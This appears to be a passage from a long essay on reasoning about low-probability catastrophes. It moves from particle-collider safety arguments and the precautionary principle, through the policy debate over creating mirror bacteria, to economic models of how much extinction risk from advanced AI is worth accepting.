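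Ord and colleagues used retractions as a starting point for estimating how often arguments fail. One study of medical journals estimated that editors would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This range probably understates the rate of serious flaws, because many never lead to a retraction. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, however. An argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. The main calculation by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

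The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that a model can be faulty even when skilled physicists build it and know that the stakes are high. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a world that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. After correcting for this effect, they put the risk from accelerators at less than 10⁻¹² a year, which is lower than the earlier bound from the stars. The discovery shows that experts can miss a gap in an important argument, but it did not reveal any additional danger.

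P(disaster | unsound) is the most disputable number in the formula, because an argument can be wrong in a way that has nothing to do with whether the experiment is safe. Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody knew what value to use for the LHC, so they worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the second term of the formula must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the LHC started.

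A second argument can greatly reduce the total risk if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Using independent arguments is the strength of Giddings and Mangano's approach, which Ord and colleagues praised. But truly independent arguments are rare. Kent pointed out that bounds from cosmic rays also depend on theory, so a mistake about the physics could undermine both the theoretical and observational arguments.

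### Whether the formula would block everything

If the formula lets anyone turn a doubt into a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, it seems to rule out almost any activity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) raises this objection to taking low-probability disasters seriously, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply does not work for colliders, because even most critics thought a disaster was very unlikely.

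Ord and colleagues considered dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that this won't destroy the world, and putting one in a thousand into the formula twice would again give one in a million. They argued that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could cause a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the expected losses cancel out. As with the mugger's threats, though, the two probabilities would have to be almost exactly equal. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a difference of one in a billion amounts to 6.5 expected deaths.

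A simpler reason to reject one in a million for the pencil is that the world can end only once. If people perform ten billion trivial acts today, each equally likely to end the world today, the chance for each can't be more than one in ten billion. Anyone who expects the world to survive the day must put it lower still. So Ord and colleagues' illustrative figures can't apply to everyday acts. This limit doesn't rule them out for a new collider, because very few experiments reach conditions that no laboratory has reached before, and physicists had described specific ways these experiments might go wrong.

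The objection is stronger for that small group of experiments, at least if the limits are as strict as Kent's. If a flaw would bring a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹² to keep the second term below 10⁻¹⁵. That would require four fully independent arguments, each with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. Few safety cases could meet this standard, so in practice a published mechanism for disaster might be enough to stop an experiment.

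Kent accepted that strict limits could delay or prevent some interesting experiments, but he thought it too early to conclude that they would make progress impossible. In his view, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly strengthened the bounds for RHIC. If people found they could not apply a limit consistently, they would have to reconsider it.

The formula also has to be applied to the decision not to run the experiment, so a critic who counts unlikely flaws in the case for running it must also count equally unlikely benefits. Kent noted that the chance of a life-saving discovery need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵, though research could also lead to harmful discoveries. If cancelling a collider raised the probability of extinction from another cause by one in a million, that increase would offset the one-in-a-million risk in the worked example.

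Ord and colleagues accepted that their own argument might also be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still about a hundred times the report's figure. They recommended that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two take turns criticising each other's work. Kent had suggested something similar in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He observed that in everyday research scientists rightly dismiss ideas that have at best a 1% chance of being correct, but that someone trying to rule out a global catastrophe has to take even a one-in-a-million chance of error seriously.

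## The precautionary principle and mirror bacteria

Kent, like Ord and colleagues, wanted better estimates of the chance that a collider would cause a disaster. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for cases where nobody can estimate such a chance well. Its supporters want governments to guard against a possible catastrophe before scientists have established how likely it is. In December 2024, a group of scientists used similar reasoning to argue that nobody should create mirror bacteria, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

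### Rules that need no probability

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, if there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers this close to a truism, because no reasonable rule would make governments wait for full certainty before taking a measure that is worth its cost. Expected utility theory, for example, has no such requirement.

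The risk researcher Terje Aven gave a stronger version in 2010. In his version, if an activity could have serious consequences and scientists are uncertain about them, people should either take precautions or give up the activity. Aven did not limit this to cost-effective precautions, so it can conflict with expected utility theory.

Maximin, which judges each act only by its worst outcome, is stricter still. An agent who follows it should turn down a gain of 1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted conditions from John Rawls and defended maximin only for cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about any gain above what maximin guarantees, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes.

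Maximin also requires every act to have a worst outcome. In the reversed St Petersburg game, the possible losses are 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a larger loss is always possible. If an agent must choose between a 10% chance and a 90% chance of having to play, neither act has a worst outcome, so maximin cannot rank them. Comparing the limits of the losses would work if they were 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, which approach 100, but the losses in the St Petersburg game have no finite limit. If the losses are capped, both acts have the same worst outcome, so maximin treats a 10% chance of playing as no better than a 90% chance.

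In 2014 the risk writer Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued that no benefit can justify a risk of ruin to humanity or to life on Earth. By ruin they meant a loss from which there is no recovery. If each exposure has probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows for any fixed p above zero. With a p of 1 in 10,000, the chance of survival is about 90% after 1,000 exposures, 37% after 10,000, and 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. They applied this argument only to irreversible harm that can spread widely. They thought genetically modified crops could do such harm, but that nuclear accidents do mostly local damage.

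Their argument is persuasive as a warning against taking the same risk again and again, but a single exposure at 1 in 10,000 still leaves a 99.99% chance of survival. Even an endless series of risks need not end in ruin. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 the first time and halves each time after that, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 2 in 10,000. Asteroids pose a risk of ruin every year, so the long-run chance of survival would approach zero even if people took no risks of their own. Like Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's existence, the ruin argument does not help people choose when every option carries some risk of ruin.

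### Ignoring small differences in risk

A rule that let any increase in catastrophic risk outweigh any benefit would forbid almost everything. Most defenders of the precautionary principle therefore accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods and ignore risks that seem too small to matter. Stefánsson proved two theorems showing that these concessions are hard to combine. The theorems require only comparisons of likelihood, such as "this policy is more likely to cause a catastrophe than that one", but they are easier to follow with numbers.

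Suppose first that the rule doesn't apply to small differences in risk. A planner must prefer the safer of two policies if its chance of causing a given catastrophe is lower by at least 0.1 percentage points. When the difference is smaller, she may accept the extra risk for a large enough benefit.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | 0 |
| B | 1.06% | 100 |
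| C | 1.12% | 200 |

Suppose she thinks a benefit of 100 makes up for an extra 0.06 points of risk. She then judges B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B. But C is 0.12 points riskier than A, so the rule requires her to prefer A to C. Her preferences are therefore not transitive. A company that wanted policy C could get it from her by asking for B first, although she would have refused a direct request for C.

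Martin Peterson had proved a similar theorem in 2006 using stronger assumptions, including that an ordinary benefit can exactly balance some increase in catastrophic risk. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, objected in 2014 that a planner cannot say what would be an exact balance if she can only sort outcomes into "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and evidence into equally rough grades. Stefánsson's theorem avoids this objection because it assumes only that a large enough benefit can at least make up for some increase in risk.

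Expected utility theory avoids the inconsistency by counting every increase in risk, however small. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000, moving from A to B adds 60 to the expected loss and gains 100, as does moving from B to C, so C is the best policy. If the loss would be 200,000, each move adds 120 to the expected loss for the same gain, so A is the best. But this calculation requires a figure for the loss, and people often turn to the precautionary principle because they don't have one.

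### Ignoring risks below a threshold

Another version of the rule ignores any catastrophic risk below 0.1% and requires a planner to prefer a policy below this threshold to one above it. Stefánsson showed that this version can satisfy transitivity but has a different problem. For example, a regulator might have to decide whether farmers may replace the pesticides they use on two crops with more effective ones.

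| | Risk with the old pesticide | Risk with the new pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| First crop | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Second crop | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Both crops together | 0.04% | 0.12% |

Each new pesticide is below the threshold. Suppose each is also useful enough to make up for its extra risk. The regulator should then consider each new pesticide at least as good as the one it replaces. But replacing both raises the total risk above 0.1%, so the rule requires her to prefer keeping both old pesticides to replacing both.

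This violates a condition that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. If one alternative is at least as good as another in each of its parts, it should be at least as good overall. The condition is unreasonable when the parts affect each other. For example, someone might prefer having a few drinks to staying sober on any given evening, but prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. Stefánsson therefore applies the condition only where the parts do not interact. The conflict remains, because the risks from the two pesticides can add up even if neither changes the other's effects.

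As a result, the regulator cannot safely judge each pesticide when someone applies for approval. She has to consider it together with every other chemical that anyone might ever want to use, which is impossible in practice. She could divide the permitted risk among future applicants, but her decision on one pesticide would then depend on how many others she expected. An individual who ignores tiny probabilities faces the same difficulty if she applies her threshold to a whole series of risky acts.

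Steel told Stefánsson that he reads the theorems as showing which principles of standard decision theory a defender of precaution must give up. Sub-alternative dominance is probably the easiest to give up. Stefánsson grants that, unlike transitivity, it may not be a requirement of consistency, though a regulator who abandons it loses the convenience of deciding one case at a time.

Thomas Boyer-Kassem rejected the trade-offs instead, arguing that catastrophes and ordinary goods may be incommensurable. Stefánsson replied that two goods can be hard to compare in many cases but comparable in extreme ones. A person may be unable to say whether a life with more freedom and less pleasure is better than one with the reverse, yet be sure that a great deal more pleasure would outweigh a slight loss of freedom. If Boyer-Kassem means that no benefit can outweigh any increase in catastrophic risk, the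 rule becomes absolutist again. Steel notes that defenders of the principle often call the absolutist reading an unfair distortion of their view.

Defenders can also restrict the principle to cases where nobody can say which of two policies is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The theorems don't apply in those cases, but Stefánsson thinks people are almost never so ignorant. In his example, a planner who knows little about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet may still judge that it would reduce the overall chance of catastrophe.

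### Thresholds in regulation and the risks of precaution

Regulators already use thresholds for negligible risk. American agencies have often treated a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as negligible, and planners prepare for a flood expected once in a hundred years. The legal scholar Matthew Adler argued in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) that fully rational policymakers would not use such cutoffs. He thought they were at best shortcuts for people who lack the time or ability to weigh every risk, and that it was unclear which of them are good ones.

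The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested that regulators could ignore an extra dose of radiation if it is small compared with the ordinary variation in natural background radiation. This threshold is less arbitrary than a round number, but the approach is hard to extend to new kinds of catastrophe, such as one caused by an organism that has never existed, because they have no natural background rate. Also, as Kent said of asteroids, living with one danger does not justify adding another.

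For catastrophes, it also matters whether the threshold measures the risk to each person or to humanity as a whole. If a pollutant gave everyone in the world a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of fatal cancer, it would kill about 8,000 people. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would expose each person to the same risk. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would treat these two cases alike, even though the second could also prevent all future generations from existing.

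The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions also carry risks, so a rule that forbids every serious risk also forbids the precautions. Keeping a new drug off the market until its safety is certain protects some people from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it would have treated. Closing nuclear power stations may lead to more coal burning. Sunstein thought the principle seems to be a clear guide only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. He did support a narrower principle against catastrophes that takes account of costs and the dangers on each side.

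Steel answers by requiring consistency. Someone may use a version of the principle to recommend a precaution only if the same version doesn't also count against that precaution. If a drug ban could do as much harm as the drug, and the evidence for both harms is equally good, the principle can't be used to recommend either. Sunstein's objection is therefore strongest where a precaution could cause an opposite catastrophe, and much weaker where holding back means giving up little.

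### The case against creating mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Existing life can't evolve into such an organism, so a mirror bacterium will exist only if someone builds one.

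Adamala, Agashe and colleagues estimated in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that the creation of mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Two members of the group later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in an article for Think Global Health. Some of the group had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria could be a major danger.

Their argument begins with the immune system, which recognises many microbes by the shapes of their molecules. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system kills them. It might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then multiply and cause a fatal infection. Animals and plants would be vulnerable for similar reasons. Outside the body, mirror bacteria would resist the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so they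 might spread widely and evolve.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that even one that infected fewer species or invaded fewer ecosystems could do unprecedented and irreversible harm. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could use them throughout the world's ecosystems.

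The group gave no probability for any of this and set no cap on the loss. To see the effect of different caps, suppose that creating mirror bacteria would bring a benefit worth 1,000 lives if no disaster followed, and that only deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive count.

| Share of people killed in a disaster | Deaths | Break-even probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 1 in 800 |
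| 1 in 100 | 80 million | about 1 in 80,000 |
| everyone | 8 billion | about 1 in 8 million |

The choice of cap changes the break-even probability by a factor of 10,000. But if the benefit is close to zero, so is the break-even probability, whichever cap one chooses. Adamala and colleagues argued that the benefits are very limited. Mirror bacteria might help to manufacture useful mirror molecules or serve as living medicines, but chemists can make the molecules in other ways, and there are alternatives to the medicines.

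This is also why mirror bacteria fit Gardiner's conditions for maximin unusually well. There are no reliable probabilities, people who hold back give up little, and going ahead could have an unacceptable outcome. However, someone who accepts that holding back means giving up little does not need maximin, because on ordinary expected-utility reasoning even a small chance of disaster is enough to justify not creating the bacteria.

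### Who has to prove what

Adamala and colleagues placed the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror organisms, arguing that nobody should do so unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They applied this even to bacteria designed to depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. That dependence could fail as a safeguard through evolution or human error, and someone else could remove it. Others would also learn from the first success how to make mirror bacteria, so the danger would continue after the original experiment, as in the ruin argument.

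Meeting this burden could be very difficult. According to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a National University of Singapore commentary in The Straits Times, some of the feared effects cannot be confirmed without creating the organisms. Some of the evidence that could reassure people would also require creating them. If there were no other way to prove that mirror bacteria are safe, the ban would be permanent, because it would forbid the experiment needed to lift it.

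Indirect evidence could still change the estimate. Adamala and colleagues proposed studying how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, which does not require building a mirror bacterium. Zhu (2025), a biochemist at Westlake University in China, suggested that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do, because some sugar-based molecules in bacteria are less consistently left-handed or right-handed than proteins and DNA. Modelling reported in Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* suggests that ordinary cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. This is evidence against the worst ecological scenarios, but mirror bacteria that lost that competition might still harm a person they had already infected.

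Such findings would have to be very strong because the possible loss is so large. If 80 million people might die and the benefit is worth 1,000 lives, lowering the probability of disaster from 1% to 0.01% would still leave an expected loss of 8,000 lives, eight times the benefit.

### Where to draw the line

The strongest objections are that a ban might also stop work on useful mirror molecules. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and provoke a weaker immune response, which makes them useful as drugs. The Singapore commentary mentions etelcalcetide, a medicine for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Zhu adds possible uses in diagnosis, data storage and the breakdown of plastic waste. He also thinks that a mirror version of the ribosome, the cellular machine that makes proteins, could greatly speed up drug discovery. His laboratory has been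 trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016.

Adamala and colleagues did not want new restrictions on mirror molecules, so their proposal would let much of this research continue. They would stop it before anyone created a mirror bacterium, and other scientists would stop it earlier.

| Stage | Proposed limits |
|---|---|
| Individual mirror molecules | Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on this research |
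| Mirror ribosome | some scientists would stop here, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) |
| Complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Adamala and colleagues would prevent this |
| Mirror bacterium | Adamala and colleagues would prohibit research with this aim |

The tradeoff depends on where a policymaker draws the line. Giving up only the mirror bacterium would sacrifice few benefits. Giving up the mirror ribosome as well could mean losing valuable drugs, but it would make a mirror bacterium harder for anyone to build later. The bacterium's small benefits are therefore not enough to justify giving up the ribosome too, and a policymaker has to compare the extra benefits lost with the extra reduction in risk.

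Stefánsson's first theorem applies here too. Each advance in mirror biology may add only a little to the chance that someone creates a mirror bacterium, while bringing a real benefit. A planner who ignored small increases in risk could approve every step and end up with a total risk she would have rejected at the start. A fixed limit on research prevents this, even if work just beyond the limit is hardly more dangerous than work just within it.

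### Acting now or waiting for a warning

Several critics accept that mirror bacteria might be dangerous but think it is too early to impose limits. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Ellington, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin who develops synthetic organisms. He compares the proposal to banning the transistor because of worries about cybercrime 30 years later, and fears that governments will also restrict useful research. Zhu argues that if such distant possibilities justify a moratorium on basic research, they would justify precautionary rules throughout biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

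The comparison with transistors leaves out the difference in benefits. Banning transistors would have meant losing modern computing, while Adamala and colleagues can name almost nothing that only mirror bacteria would provide. Zhu's warning is a good reason not to restrict research whenever someone imagines a disaster, but few technologies have both a detailed mechanism for worldwide harm and so little benefit from the final step, which here is creating the bacteria. His argument is stronger against limits on earlier steps, such as making a mirror ribosome.

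Zhu would rather update the rules as knowledge grows. He proposes a checkpoint when scientists first assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living things. Building a mirror cell from scratch would be much harder, so he expects governments would still have time to prevent harmful ones. Meanwhile, researchers could learn more about the danger and develop enzymes to detect and destroy mirror organisms. Evans and four colleagues also prefer decision points to a ban. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025) describes their approach as a "careful mediator between permission and prohibition".

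*Mirror Life*, a strategy published in July 2026 by the American research institute RAND, argues that the usual practice of watching a technology and managing its harms as they appear would fail here, because containment may be impossible once a viable mirror organism exists. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary in Homeland Security News Wire, adds that there are few reliable early warning signs. Zhu disagrees about the warning signs, since his checkpoint is supposed to be one.

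A recent experiment shows that the checkpoint could be hard to recognise. Earlier in 2026, according to the Singapore commentary, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living components that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The commentary does not count this cell as alive. Whether it comes close enough to Zhu's milestone depends on how many generations a cell must last to count as self-replicating. The commentary also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. If he is right, governments would have less time after the checkpoint than Zhu expects.

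In expected-utility terms, waiting is better if the research it allows is worth more than q × L, where L is the loss and q is the chance that waiting leads to a disaster that earlier limits would have prevented. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone creates mirror bacteria because governments waited, and a 1 in 100 chance that the bacteria then kill 80 million people. The expected loss would then be 800 lives. Unrestricted research on mirror ribosomes could plausibly be worth more than that, but research aimed at the bacterium itself probably could not. If the checkpoint were ten times less reliable, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives.

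### Decisions up to late 2026

Official bodies have mostly accepted the distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, separates research on mirror components from research on anything that can replicate itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief published in March 2026, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", and calls for a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has gone further and called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life.

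*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which mainly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. The policy justifies its bans on the grounds that the potential benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks. But a funding agency cannot approve prohibited research by finding that a particular project is worthwhile.

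The ban covers much more than mirror organisms, and Sunstein's objection is stronger for the other research it covers. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concerns among infectious disease experts that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The wider ban might therefore contribute to a catastrophe itself, in the form of a future pandemic. Nobody has described a comparable danger from not creating mirror bacteria.

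The policy also leaves gaps. It does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves foreign countries, institutions or people that the government lists as a concern. It encourages, but does not require, institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, though refusing could affect their eligibility for future funds. A working group is to explore further measures on privately funded research. According to Infection Control Today, the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026.

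No country can remove the risk by itself, because a mirror bacterium made anywhere could spread everywhere. A national ban helps only as much as it lowers the total chance that someone creates a mirror bacterium. RAND therefore wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, since secret research could make rivals suspect each other of developing a weapon. When the Singapore commentary was written, after a meeting there on 28 and 29 September 2026, no binding worldwide ban existed, and scientists still disagreed about how far short of creating a mirror bacterium the research should stop.

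## How fast to build advanced AI

Society would lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria, but giving up advanced AI might mean losing cures for diseases and much faster economic growth. Much of the debate in 2026 was therefore about whether building AI more slowly would make a catastrophe less likely.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, had by that October given up mathematical research to work on AI safety and was setting up an institute for it. That month *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026) gave a short calculation in favour of trying to reduce the danger. If mathematicians can lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, the mathematician Gowers wrote, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, which is the world's population of a little over eight billion multiplied by 0.001.

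The result depends on how much somebody can lower the risk, not on how large it is. Gowers was very unsure how likely extinction is, and until recently he had worried more about climate change. His calculation leaves out the cost, which is reasonable for an institute that employs a few mathematicians, but slowing down a whole industry would cost much more.

### What each side puts in the table

Choosing how fast to build advanced AI requires a larger table than the earlier one, because slowing down could prevent a disaster, cause one or make no difference.

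| | Safe at either speed | Disaster only if fast | Disaster only if slow | Disaster at either speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build fast** | 0 | −L | 0 | −L |
| **Slow down** | −d | −d | −L | −L |

Here L is the loss from a disaster, and d is the loss from getting the benefits of AI later. Let q be the probability that only fast development would end in disaster, and r the probability that only slow development would. Slowing down has the higher expected utility if (q − r) × L is greater than the expected loss from delay. The last column doesn't affect the choice.

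Supporters of a slowdown think that q is substantial and d is small. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that progress would still seem fast. Opponents can agree that extinction would be a terrible loss but reject a slowdown because they think AI is safe at either speed, expect many people to die because of the delay, or expect a less careful developer to take the lead.

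Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If the chance were fixed, q and r would both be zero, and slowing down would have a drawback but no benefit. Amodei's case for slowing down therefore depends on the claim that developers can change the odds.

### Growth against extinction

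In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to use it, and if people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever. Jones chose 10%, well above the American average of about 2% a year, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He said he made up the risk figures.

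The best time to stop depends on how much a year of life is worth. Jones used a typical American value of $250,000, which is about six times annual consumption of about $40,000 per person. If v is this ratio, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as v is less than g/δ. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10.

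The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while staying alive still matters a great deal. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which is η in Weitzman's climate model. Jones set the utility of death at 0. With today's consumption set at 1, this gives the following utility functions.

- **Log utility (risk aversion of 1):** u(c) = 6 + log c, and v = 6 + log c.
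- **Risk aversion of 2:** u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and v = 7c − 1.

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility, however rich people already are, so utility has no upper limit. With a risk aversion of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the next adds 0.25. Utility is already 6 and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better. Utility has an upper limit for any risk aversion above 1. This kind of utility function made losses unlimited in Weitzman's model as consumption fell towards zero, but in Jones's model it caps the gains, while extinction is a finite loss.

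For v to reach 10 under log utility, log c must rise to 4, so consumption must become 55 times as large. With a risk aversion of 2, 7c − 1 must equal 10, so consumption must rise by only 57%.

| Risk aversion | Best number of years to use AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

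If the estimated yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's v of 6. With log utility, society should then not use AI at all, instead of using it for 40 years.

In this model, people with low incomes should accept more risk because extra consumption benefits them more. With a risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and would want to use AI even at a 2% yearly risk of extinction. But people can't choose their own level of risk, since extinction would kill everyone.

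Jones's second model compares adopting AI with never adopting it. Adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction and, if humanity survives, faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
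|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% limit depends on utility having an upper bound. If consumption would otherwise never grow, infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to 7, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 1 in 7. But people would get richer without AI too, and with Jones's growth and discount rates this halves the limit to 1 in 14, or 7.1%. Under log utility, which has no upper bound, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones found unappealing.

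Longer lives make a much bigger difference than extra consumption. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the bound limits the utility of each year, not the number of years. As Jones put it, mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the extinction risk worth accepting to build advanced AI. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, Jones found that less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, because more is at stake. But if AI halves mortality, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future people would live longer. These results depend on adding up everyone's utility over time. Jones also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledged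 that people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk.

### Spending to reduce the risk

The risk is fixed in those models, but people can also pay to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies will build advanced AI anyway and calculated how much of GDP a country should spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

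In the baseline case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending on safety can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones found that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP. If it is 0.1%, the best policy is to spend nothing, because the first dollar spent on safety would do less good than a dollar of consumption.

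Nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in nearly two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. Zero was best mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A slowdown that reduces growth also gives up income for safety, so a government could compare it with spending the same amount on safety research.

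These calculations include only the interests of people alive now. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley defend the narrower approach for governments, arguing that democratic governments can't base policy on counting all future generations because it would require extreme sacrifices from the present one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

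### Disputes over the probability of extinction

People sometimes dismiss all such calculations as Pascal's wager or Pascal's mugging. The writer Tom Chivers was drawn to this comparison even though he took the danger seriously, according to the title of a 2021 interview listed in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). The usual reply is that the stated probabilities are not tiny. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. Gowers notes that people in some circles would not consider it extreme to estimate a 30% chance of extinction within five years.

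Other experts give much lower figures. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2023 post in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun put the risk below 1%. That could mean 0.5%, for which optimal spending in Jones's model is 8.3% of GDP, or one in a million, for which it is zero.

In Jones's model, with a risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10%, the survey figure of 5% is just above the highest acceptable risk, and the figure of 10% is about twice that limit. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises well above both figures. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to adopt AI because they expect different medical benefits.

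The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance, so they must rely on personal judgment. The survey supports this criticism, since different questions produced medians of 5% and 10%.

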